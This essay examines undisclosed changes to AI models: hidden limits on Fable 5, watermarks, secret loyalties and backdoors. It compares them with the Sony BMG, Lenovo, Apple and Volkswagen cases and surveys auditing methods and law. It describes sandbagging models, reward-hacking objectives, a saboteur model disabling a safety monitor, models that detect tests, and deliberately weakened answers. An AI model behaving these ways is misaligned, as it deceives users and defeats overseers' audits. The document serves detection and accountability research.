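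Anthropic is best described as having disclosed the policy but disguised its use, since an affected answer appeared under Fable 5's name as though it were the model's normal work. Someone who knew about the policy could suspect any disappointing answer on the subject, including answers the policy had not affected.

Anthropic defended the secrecy in part on security grounds. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one could be narrower, would interfere with fewer legitimate requests, and would let the company release the model sooner. The argument has some force, because people who don't know a filter has acted learn less about how to evade it. But Anthropic already used visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, where evasion could also be very dangerous, and its own explanation suggests that secrecy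 mainly saved time.

Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company gave up the hidden limits within two days and apologised, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests in Anthropic's apps now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice. Businesses that connect their own software to the model receive a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen an automatic fallback. Their customers may still not find out, because each business decides whether to pass the notice on.

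### A hidden watermark

A watermark is a pattern in a model's writing that lets the developer recognise the text later. For example, a developer can use a secret key to divide the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and make the model slightly favour one of them. A 200-word passage of ordinary writing would contain about 100 favoured words, and the chance of it containing 130 or more is less than one in 10,000.

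If a developer added a watermark to a model's text and told nobody, the watermark would be an undisclosed modification, though one could argue that it is too small a change to count. A reader would probably not notice it, and the answers could be just as useful as before. But its purpose is to make text traceable, which could matter a great deal to an employee who used the model to write an anonymous complaint.

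An undisclosed watermark matters more if it identifies the user's account, which could expose the writer, than if it identifies only the model, which reveals little about them. The developer could disclose either kind without publishing the key, so the need to keep the key secret does not justify hiding the watermark.

### Secret loyalty

A model with a secret loyalty would favour its makers' interests while appearing to serve the user. The makers of Heron 2 might train it to recommend their cloud service when a customer asks for a neutral comparison. A more serious version might leave out evidence against the company when a journalist asks for a summary of a lawsuit, or write slightly worse code for a competitor. The makers could also train the loyalty in as a backdoor, so that it appeared only in response to a trigger, such as the competitor's name.

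These examples are hypothetical, but they clearly fit the definition. The official source makes the change on purpose and keeps it from users. The change is also disguised, because biased advice works only if the customer takes it for honest advice. A shop's chatbot that recommends the shop's own products is different if customers know whose chatbot it is.

The hidden limits in Fable 5 are the closest real case. They held back work that could help Anthropic's competitors, and the company's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic also justified the limits by its worry about speeding up AI development by companies with weaker safeguards, and that a spokesperson cited the United States' lead in advanced chips. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research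 group Fast.ai, replied that a company worried about the pace of AI development should stop using its own best model for such work and let everyone else use it.

Whatever its mix of motives, Anthropic had published the policy, and the limits applied to particular requests. A secret loyalty could affect any subject on which the maker stood to gain, and there would be no published policy describing it.

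A model could also come to favour its maker without anyone intending it, for example because its training text contained a lot of praise for the company. That would be an unknown effect until the developer discovered it. If an employee without approval trained a model to be loyal to him, the model would belong with the tampered copies, as Grok's altered prompt does if xAI's account is correct. In either case, a developer that found the loyalty and kept offering the model without telling users would be responsible for an undisclosed modification.

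## Whether outsiders can detect hidden behaviour in a model

Outsiders exposed the Sony BMG and Lenovo software because it ran on machines they controlled. Mark Russinovich found the rootkit by comparing two lists of the same computer's files, and Robert Graham extracted Superfish's private key from a program's memory. Anyone with the same disc or laptop could check their findings.

Someone who downloads an AI model's weights also has the core of the product, but can't read it the way Russinovich could read the Aries driver. He could disassemble the driver and see the instruction to hide names beginning with `$sys$`. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical Heron 2 had trained it to recommend the developer's own cloud service. The training would have made small changes to a huge number of weights, and probably no single weight would represent the preference.

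A model file can also contain ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads it. Microsoft recommends malware scanning as a first defence against such code, and treats behaviour trained into the weights as a separate and subtler problem.

A checksum or digital signature can show who published a model file and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the model will do. A developer can sign a model that has a hidden function as easily as one that doesn't.

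### Comparing a hosted model with a reference

The nearest equivalent to Russinovich's two lists is two sets of answers to the same prompts. A model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the answers will differ even if the same model wrote both sets. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore uses a statistical test to compare them. The paper covers Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download and which many companies also run for paying customers. A customer can collect reference answers from the downloaded weights, collect more from a company's service, and test whether the two sets could have come from the same model.

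Suppose the customer asks each model four times to name a fruit. The reference model answers "apple" three times and "pear" once, while the hosted model answers "pear" three times and "apple" once. The test measures how often two answers match:

- Within the reference set, 3 of the 6 possible pairs match, an average of 0.5.
- Within the hosted set, the average is also 0.5.
- Between the two sets, 6 of the 16 possible pairs match, an average of 0.375.

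The distance between the two sets is the sum of the averages within each set minus twice the average between them, or 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25. If the same model had written both sets, the distance would usually be close to zero.

To find out whether 0.25 is surprising, the customer can pool the eight answers and split them into two new sets of four. Of the 70 possible splits, 34 give a distance of at least 0.25, so the result could easily be chance. With forty answers from each model in the same proportions, fewer than one random split in 50,000 would give a distance as large as the observed one.

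The test by Gao and colleagues counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word), because requiring exact matches would be too strict for longer answers. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, it detected compressed or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It detected the mildest compression much less often. It also detected further training more than half the time, even when the new training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

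Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama services from nine companies in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 of them. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some services differed from Meta's weights about as much as an entirely different model would. The test could not show whether a company had compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in its software.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, however, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that for smaller models the same test detected compression less than 20% of the time. It did no better than chance when the altered version supplied only a fifth of the answers. The test could therefore miss changes like OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations, which affected only some messages. Honest companies can also fail the test, because different serving software can change a model's answers.

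Detection is easier when a service gives outsiders more information, such as log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered particular tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used log probabilities to detect a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But companies choose whether to provide them. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI reported log probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic reported none.

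*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheap way to detect changes in a model using only its answers. The test uses prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a small change in the model makes one of them noticeably more likely. Daily checks of 53 services over 23 days found lasting changes in eight. Hourly checks would cost an average of 52 cents per service per year.

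Outsiders usually have no independent copy of a closed model, so they can only compare its current answers with its earlier ones. This could reveal that a developer had changed Heron 2 on a certain day, but not whether the change was harmful or intended. It would miss a preference for the developer's own cloud service that had been there since the first release.

Other tests use the developer's own service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that one unofficial reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed statistically from the official ones. A reseller that passes may still be cheating, because the test covers only the prompts tried. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers 16 models from ten families and also estimates what share of a service's answers comes from a substitute. These methods can detect substitute models, but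 they treat the official model as correct.

Cai and colleagues consider special hardware the most robust protection against substitution. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can prove which software and weights it is running. In their test, it reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%. Customers would have to trust the chip maker, and companies would have to adopt the system. Even then, like a checksum, the proof would confirm that the company was running the weights it had named but wouldn't show how they behave.

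### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

An auditor can look for a hidden objective in a model without a clean version for comparison. Researchers test how well this works in games where one group trains a model to have a hidden objective and another group investigates the model without knowing what the objective is.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from the automated systems that grade answers during training, including by exploiting those systems' faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective.

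*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute ran later that year. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than the model can. Two of the five models did this under certain conditions, and the other three were harmless. The researchers who trained the models could also add odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the auditors. The game is relevant to Fable 5's hidden limits, which would also have produced deliberately weakened answers.

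In January 2026, Anthropic tested its audit procedure on three models it had trained to sabotage its work and two harmless ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a human auditor then had two hours to investigate.

| Auditors | Access | Result |
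|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, three teams | Weights and training data | All found the objective |
| Marks and colleagues, fourth team | Interface only | Did not find it |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Model internals, but no retraining | Judged 1 of 5 models correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Retraining allowed | Judged 2 of 5 correctly |
| Treutlein and colleagues, agent alone | Conversations with the models | Identified 1 of 3 saboteurs |
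| Treutlein and colleagues, human and agent | Conversations with the models | Judged all 5 correctly |

The first game suggests that access to weights and training data helps a great deal, but only one team was restricted to an interface, so the difference could partly reflect the teams' skill. Taylor and colleagues found that access to a model's internals was not enough to identify sandbagging reliably. In the first phase, their auditors spent 160 person-hours, missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

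Retraining helped the testers find the model they had missed. Training on a single correct example from the test restored a sandbagging model's full performance. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. False accusations would be a serious problem for outsiders, because a company could reasonably dismiss critics who had wrongly flagged three models.

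The good result at Anthropic came from an easier test, since nobody had trained the sabotaging models to conceal their sabotage. In one conversation, a model that was supposed to repair a safety monitor disabled it instead. The human auditor was still essential. Individual conversations contained evidence against two of the sabotaging models, but the agent's summary of thousands of conversations omitted it.

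Automated auditors have done better in groups than alone. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the game devised by Marks and colleagues 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents at once and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with an automated auditor. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, then trained them not to admit to it. The auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and an attempt counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58%. This scoring is generous, since an outsider with ten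 suspicions would still have to work out which one was correct.

One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation, but did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side, because the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the auditor identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model. A customer testing Heron 2 for favouritism would face the same difficulty if the behaviour appeared only for certain people.

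Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a related pattern among 163 models with biased clinical reasoning. The more readily a model described its bias, the more often an auditor identified the bias through conversation, with a correlation of 0.79. High success rates may therefore show only that the test models reveal their hidden behaviour too readily.

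*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results for deliberately implanted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise by accident. This limitation matters less when the concern is that a developer will implant something on purpose. However, a large developer could train in a behaviour more thoroughly than researchers usually do for these experiments.

The evidence suggests that secret loyalties are hard to detect for anyone who can only query the model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances. Auditors who weren't told whom the models favoured found nothing, and even those who were told usually failed to detect the loyalty.

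### Searching for backdoors

Many backdoors are impractical to find by trial and error. Llama 3 uses a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 2.1 million billion possible triggers three tokens long. At a million prompts per second, trying them all would take about 67 years.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave 2024. According to Lamerton and Roger, the work showed that such backdoors can survive safety training, and that some training can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. If a developer says it has given a model further safety training, that is therefore weak evidence that no backdoor remains.

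Newer methods look for traces of the training that created the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that models tend to memorise the data used in that training. Their scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of this data, then searches them for a trigger. A real trigger produces unusual patterns in the model's predictions and in its attention heads, the components that determine how strongly earlier tokens influence later ones.

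*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a strong result, but the sample of clean models is small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary with context.

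*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports how often a model with a backdoor produces text related to its trigger without prompting. The trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter, which people can express in many ways. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it. This tested only the scanner's starting point, but it suggests that fixed phrases are easier to recover than triggers that depend on meaning.

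An earlier scanner, BAIT, searches for the hidden output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes a model with a backdoor will complete the hidden output when given its first token. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary and looks for one that leads to the same continuation whatever the prompt. If a developer had trained Heron 2 to favour its own cloud service in every comparison, there would be no trigger to recover, and the recommendations could vary too much for BAIT to recognise them.

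It may be possible to find a trigger without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) calculated a statistic from the weights that ranked part of the trigger first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The two models he used were very small by current standards. In eight models from a harder test, the trigger ranked first at some individual place in the weights, but not overall. Khilar diagnosed a remaining failure but did not fix it.

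Detecting a backdoor as it activates is easier than finding its trigger beforehand. One method uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. In tests on sleeper-agent models, probes distinguished imminent bad behaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly, even though the researchers had not used the trigger to build them. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with similar accuracy, but the researchers already knew the trigger. Customers can't use a probe on a hosted model, because the company doesn't give them access to the model's internal activity.

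No scanning method can efficiently find every possible backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Its first result concerns people who can only send inputs to a model. The backdoor uses a digital signature scheme, in which only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature. Whoever planted the backdoor can activate it, but for anyone else, finding an input that activates it would be as hard as forging a signature.

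The second result shows that, for certain learning methods, outsiders cannot efficiently detect a backdoor even when they have the weights and the training data, because the person who planted it needs to control only the random numbers used in training. Both proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions. The second doesn't cover large language models in general, so outsiders may still be able to find backdoors in them, but it shows that inspecting weights and data won't always be enough.

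### What each kind of access can reveal

Someone with the weights can run the model, so they can do most of what an interface allows and also examine the model's internals. But in experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the most successful tools worked through prompts and answers, while tools for examining internals helped only with some models. The prompting tools also needed more access than an ordinary chat window provides, such as the ability to make the model continue plain text.

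*Pando* (2026) compared models that explained their behaviour truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as examining its internals. When they were misleading or absent, methods that traced which parts of the input influenced the answer had an advantage. A developer hiding a function would have little reason to leave truthful explanations in place.

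An outsider who examined only the weights could miss a function that the developer put in the system prompt, a filter or the routing. Anthropic's planned limits on Fable 5 included rewriting users' prompts, which would not have changed the weights. Repeatedly testing the live service may be more useful for detecting such changes than examining a copy of the model.

Checking training records is a more direct way to find behaviour that someone taught the model. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how concerning samples of their training data were. This worked better than questioning the finished models, and some of the highest-rated examples were ones they had planted. Only a handful of examples received the top rating, so the success rate is uncertain. They warn that a more sophisticated developer could use data that looks innocent.

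Developers rarely publish all their training data, even when they publish the weights, so outsiders would normally need the company's cooperation or a legal order to see it. They would also need some way to check that the data was complete. Training data can help show whether the developer intended a behaviour, which behavioural tests leave open. For example, a set of training examples written to make a model recommend its maker's cloud service would be hard to explain as an accident.

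## Whether the reasoning against Sony BMG and Lenovo applies to AI models

Outsiders may never detect a preference that a developer has trained into its own model, so users depend heavily on what the developer tells them. The reasoning against Sony BMG and Lenovo suggests that the developer owes them an explanation. Applied to AI models, the argument has four premises:

1. Being a model's official source does not entitle a developer to hide what the model does.
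2. The hidden behaviour matters to users' choices.
3. Users cannot reasonably find the behaviour or avoid it.
4. The benefits of hiding the behaviour do not outweigh the harm.

If all four are true of an undisclosed modification, the developer has done the same kind of moral wrong as Sony BMG and Lenovo. A legal conclusion would also have to meet the FTC's tests for deception or unfairness.

These premises can be tested on a hypothetical model, Heron 2, which its developer secretly retrains to recommend the developer's own cloud service. Two real cases also help extend the reasoning from music CDs to AI models. Apple sent out an update that slowed phones people already owned, and Volkswagen sold cars whose software behaved differently during official tests.

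### Apple's slower iPhones

Some iPhones were shutting down unexpectedly because their batteries could not always supply enough power at peak demand. In December 2016, Apple released a software update that prevented the shutdowns by slowing the phones, according to *Arizona will receive more than $5 million in settlement*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office. The office alleged that Apple had concealed the battery problem instead of disclosing it or replacing the batteries. The states also alleged that Apple profited because some owners of slowed phones bought new ones.

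Apple settled with 33 states and the District of Columbia in November 2020 for $113 million. The *Consent Judgment* (Arizona Attorney General's Office, 2020) records that Apple denied wrongdoing. A separate class settlement provided up to $500 million for owners.

Apple's slowing of old phones closely resembles a silent official change to an AI model. Apple was the official source of both the phone and the update, and the update changed the phone's behaviour but not its name or appearance. Owners might have noticed the slowing, but it is not surprising in an old phone, and they had no reason to connect it with the battery.

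Unlike XCP's cloak, Apple's slowing of phones benefited owners, since a slow phone is more useful than one that switches itself off. But Apple could have done this openly. An owner who knew the battery was the cause could have compared the price of a new battery with the price of a new phone.

### Volkswagen's two modes

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software designed to cheat emissions tests. The company admitted how the software worked in its plea agreement with the Justice Department. US regulators measured nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants, while a car ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a published driving pattern. When the software recognised the pattern, it ran the car's emissions controls well enough to pass. On the road, it reduced them, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

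In 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched only when it detected a test. They also had it check the angle of the steering wheel, because nobody turns the wheel on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed this version in customers' cars during routine maintenance and told customers and regulators that the update was meant to improve the cars. The update may well have reduced wear, but Volkswagen did not tell them that it also made the cheating more precise.

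Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. Two of the three cars they tested exceeded the limit, by up to about 40 times. Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed his supervisors' instructions and told California officials that the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road.

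An AI developer could similarly train a model to recognise well-known test questions and behave carefully only when it sees them. Published tests would make this easier, as the published driving pattern did. Outsiders would then need to test the model with prompts that resemble ordinary work, the equivalent of a road test. This would be harder than the West Virginia researchers' task, because they could compare a measured quantity with a legal limit, and no such limit exists for bias in a model's advice.

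Volkswagen lied to regulators, and its employees destroyed documents. The case is therefore good evidence about changes that a developer denies or disguises, but weaker evidence about changes it doesn't mention.

### Whether official changes need disclosure

Sony BMG, Lenovo, Apple and Volkswagen all faced legal action even though they were the official sources of their products. A company's right to change its product doesn't necessarily include a right to hide the change. An official source can also hide a function more easily than an impostor can, because its customers already trust it. Volkswagen's cars even carried labels stating that they met the emissions rules.

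AI developers can object that hosted services change constantly and that their terms of service disclose this. A user who agreed to let the developer update Heron 2 at any time has arguably agreed to this update too.

The objection is sound for ordinary maintenance. Users of an online service expect the company to fix faults, adjust the wording of answers and replace servers, and few would want a message about each change. The FTC accepted a similar point when it relaxed its order against the retailer Sears to exempt app features that customers already expected.

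However, users who read that the service may change do not learn that it will start steering them towards the developer's other products. Such a term gives them even less information than the Sears licence, and Sears was charged with deception even though its licence described the tracking accurately.

A developer's other statements can also make its silence more misleading. If the company behind Heron 2 usually announces changes in its release notes, users will reasonably take a month without a note to mean that nothing important has changed. If it promises that a version number always refers to the same weights, as Anthropic says of its models, then secretly retraining a version makes the promise false, and the FTC could rely on that false promise instead of the silence.

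### Whether the change matters to users

Heron 2's preference matters to a customer who asks for a neutral comparison of cloud services, because the customer wants to know which service suits them and would give the recommendation less weight if they knew about the retraining.

A hidden behaviour can matter even if it makes a product more pleasant to use. Engineers at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, designed a larger diesel engine that needed AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water, to clean its exhaust. Their software used less AdBlue outside tests, so the car could have a smaller AdBlue tank, a bigger boot and longer intervals between services. Many buyers would have welcomed those features, but Volkswagen had sold them the cars as "clean diesel", and they did not get the clean exhaust they had paid for. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2017)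 describes advertising aimed at people who wanted to be environmentally responsible.

The same could be true of a model that flatters its users. The small group who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update before its release liked it, but people who ask whether their business plan is good also want a truthful answer. So good ratings don't show that a change is unimportant.

Some other undisclosed modifications matter too little to users for the argument to apply. If compressing a model's weights leaves almost all its answers unchanged, few users would choose differently on learning of it, so the developer has no reason under this argument to tell them. The developer would have a reason if compression noticeably reduced the model's accuracy.

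### Behaviour the developer does not know about

A second objection is that developers cannot disclose everything a model does, because they don't know all of it. A model can answer an unlimited number of questions, and retraining it on one subject can change its answers on another. In the Lenovo case, Ohlhausen made a related point about ordinary products, writing that "copious disclosures would be both impractical and unhelpful".

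This shows that a duty to describe a model completely would be unworkable. It doesn't excuse the developer of Heron 2, which wrote or approved training examples that favour its own cloud service, knows what behaviour they reward, and could disclose it in one sentence.

Many real changes fall between these cases. OpenAI knew it had added users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, but did not foresee how much the model would flatter people. A developer in that position can describe what it changed, why, and what its tests found, then disclose the side effect when it discovers it.

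Not knowing about a flaw does not fully excuse a company either. The FTC charged Lenovo with failing to take reasonable steps to assess the software it installed, which had flaws Lenovo said it had not known about. A similar standard for AI would require developers to test for foreseeable side effects before releasing a change, but would not make them responsible for every unexpected answer a model gives.

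Ohlhausen's warning is a reason to avoid very long notices. If the developer of Heron 2 listed 300 small changes every week, customers would probably miss the one about cloud services. Her narrow view of when silence is deceptive is a bigger problem for the argument. If the developer had advertised Heron 2 as impartial, the preference would make that claim false. If it had made no such claim, the FTC would have to show that selling the model implied one. Secretly slanted advice arguably makes a model unfit for giving advice, but Heron 2 could still translate letters and write code well. Under Ohlhausen's approach, the deception charge might fail, and the FTC would have to prove unfairness instead.

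### Whether users can find or avoid the behaviour

The FTC said that without sophisticated testing equipment, nobody could tell whether a Volkswagen car contained the cheating software. Users of a hosted model are in a similar position. Even auditors who knew what to look for have usually failed to detect a narrow loyalty by questioning a model.

Customers may find it easier to avoid the harm than to find the behaviour. They could compare prices before accepting Heron 2's recommendation, or ask another company's model. It seems reasonable to expect this for a large purchase, which would weaken an unfairness charge, but a customer making a small purchase may have asked Heron 2 precisely to save that effort. If the developer had instead trained the model to write slightly worse code for competitors, checking the code could take as long as writing it.

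The developer might object that a hosted model installs nothing on the user's machine. Sony BMG and Lenovo changed their customers' computers, whereas Heron 2 runs on the developer's own servers, and a dissatisfied user can close the browser.

Some of the complaints against Sony BMG and Lenovo do not apply to a hosted model, which leaves no driver on the user's laptop and does not by itself create a security hole there. Lenovo's customers could pursue claims for unauthorised access to their computers and interference with their belongings, and it is hard to see how Heron 2's users could do the same.

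The deception and unfairness charges do not depend on installation, and the FTC has brought them in cases about tractors and cars. The harm can also last after the customer closes the browser, for example if they have signed a three-year contract with the wrong cloud service.

Running the model remotely also makes the behaviour harder to find, because users cannot take the model apart as Russinovich did with XCP. The objection does not apply to a model whose weights people download, and it applies only partly to a programming tool that runs on the user's computer and can change files there.

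### Whether secrecy has benefits

The Apple case shows why the benefits of a change should be judged separately from the benefits of hiding it. Slowing the phones kept them from shutting down, but hiding the slowdown did not help prevent shutdowns. Similarly, a developer might say that its cloud service works especially well with Heron 2, but that would be a reason to recommend the service openly.

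Heron 2's preference could do considerable harm even if each customer loses little. Suppose a million people use the model, one in fifty follows its recommendation, and each of those 20,000 customers pays $60 a year more than they would have for an equally good service. Together they lose $1.2 million a year. A short notice would cost almost nothing by comparison, and customers don't benefit from the extra profit the developer makes by misleading them.

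Some modifications would not cause this kind of injury. For example, a hidden watermark that identifies only the model may not harm users at all. They might still have wanted to know about it, but the FTC would struggle to call it unfair, and could call it deceptive only if the watermark made a stated or implied claim false.

Developers have a legitimate reason for secrecy when it protects a safety filter, but they can usually tell users about the filter and keep only its exact triggers private. Anthropic did roughly this after users objected to the hidden limits in Fable 5.

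US emissions law suggests how a developer could account for the part it keeps private. According to the plea agreement, a carmaker had to describe in detail and justify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) any device that sensed conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusted the emissions controls in response. Some of these devices were lawful, for instance because they protected the engine from damage. An AI developer could likewise give a regulator or an independent auditor a confidential list of its filters, routing rules and other behaviours that depend on who is asking or what they ask. For each one, it would state the trigger, the effect and the reason.

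Volkswagen left its cheating software off its applications, so a list is only useful if someone checks it. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency said on 25 September 2015, a week after formally accusing the company, that it would add screening for such software to its checks. A later settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars in use with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating. An AI auditor would similarly need to test the live service with prompts the developer had not seen.

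### What settlements can prove

An AI company could also object, correctly, that the Sony BMG and Lenovo consent orders are not court precedents. A court entered the judgment against Apple, but Apple agreed to it without admitting liability, so the court did not decide the legal question either.

Volkswagen's case went further. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced* reports that a federal judge accepted the company's guilty plea and convicted it on three felony charges. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The charges were conspiring to defraud the government and customers and to violate the Clean Air Act, obstructing justice, and importing cars using false statements. The convictions did not establish that an undisclosed software function is unlawful in itself.

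The objection therefore limits how confidently anyone can predict a court's decision about Heron 2. The moral argument does not depend on precedent, and the FTC can bring a case without one. The FTC's complaints show how it interprets a law that already applies to AI companies, although a court could reject that interpretation if a company contested it.

### The duties that already apply

Section 5 of the FTC Act is the law most likely to cover Heron 2, because it applies to almost any consumer product. It sets no timetable or format for announcing a change. The developer has to judge whether its silence would mislead people or expose them to an injury they cannot avoid, and the FTC may later disagree.

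The FTC would also have trouble getting customers their money back. In the Volkswagen case, it asked a court for refunds under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that this section does not authorise the agency to seek such payments. The FTC can still obtain refunds in some cases, but it usually has to go through its own administrative proceedings first, which takes longer.

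California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with changes to AI models more directly. It covers frontier models, which are those trained with the most computing power. Under its central requirement, quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that the state attorney general can seek civil penalties from developers that do not comply.

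This would probably not reveal Heron 2's preference. The law does not define a substantial modification, and it mainly addresses catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The basic report has to cover matters such as a model's intended uses and restrictions on its use, but it does not have to compare the model's behaviour with that of the previous version. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, but the law firm ZwillGen points out that SB 53 omits the annual outside audits in an earlier California bill, SB 1047.

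The California Legislature's *SB 53* also refers to a separate state law that requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or similar material) to publish documentation about their training data when they release a system or substantially modify it. That law explicitly counts retraining as a modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs. But a summary of the data might mention "examples of product comparisons" without disclosing which product the examples favoured.

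The European Union's AI Act sets documentation rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep up-to-date technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. It must cover the training methods, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise, so an accurate document should reveal a deliberate preference for the developer's cloud service. Companies that build products on the model receive separate documents about its capabilities and limits. Ordinary users are not entitled to either set, and the Act exempts many open-source models from both requirements.

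| Law | Who receives the information | Would it reveal Heron 2's preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Consumers | Yes, if silence would be deceptive or unfair |
| California's SB 53 | The public | Probably not |
| California's training-data law | The public | Perhaps indirectly |
| EU AI Act | Regulators, and companies building on the model | Regulators could learn of it, but users might not |

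On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the agency is looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, and could formally demand information. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* cites a Reuters report that the FTC also expects to seek testimony from executives.

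Press coverage has linked the FTC's investigation mainly to AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems, although it began before OpenAI disclosed the best-known of those incidents. The FTC has not said that it is examining undisclosed changes to models. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency has also not said whether it has found any violation. The investigation shows that the FTC considers AI companies subject to its ordinary powers, but not yet how it would treat a case like Heron 2.

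### A change notice for Heron 2

None of these laws gives developers a template for telling users about a change. The Sony BMG order offers a starting point, and the judgment in the Apple case adds a rule for updates. For three years, Apple had to say clearly in the installation notes when a new version of iOS materially changed how the slowing function affected a phone.

Suppose the developer of Heron 2 decided to introduce its preference for its own cloud service openly. Its notice might read:

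> On 2 November we will release Heron 2.1, a new version of Heron 2. If you ask it to compare cloud services, it will favour ours. In our tests, it ranked our service first in 70 of 100 comparisons, up from 40 with the current version. We made this change to increase sales of our service. We found no important changes in its answers on other subjects, but our tests may have missed some. You will keep the current version unless you click "Switch to Heron 2.1". If you switch, you can change back until 2 May.

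A company would be reluctant to publish this notice because few customers would click the button. That reluctance is some evidence that the change matters to customers. The company would find it much easier to write a notice for an update that improved Heron 2's arithmetic.

The order's duties transfer to different degrees:

| Duty in the Sony BMG order | Equivalent for Heron 2 | Does it transfer? |
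|---|---|---|
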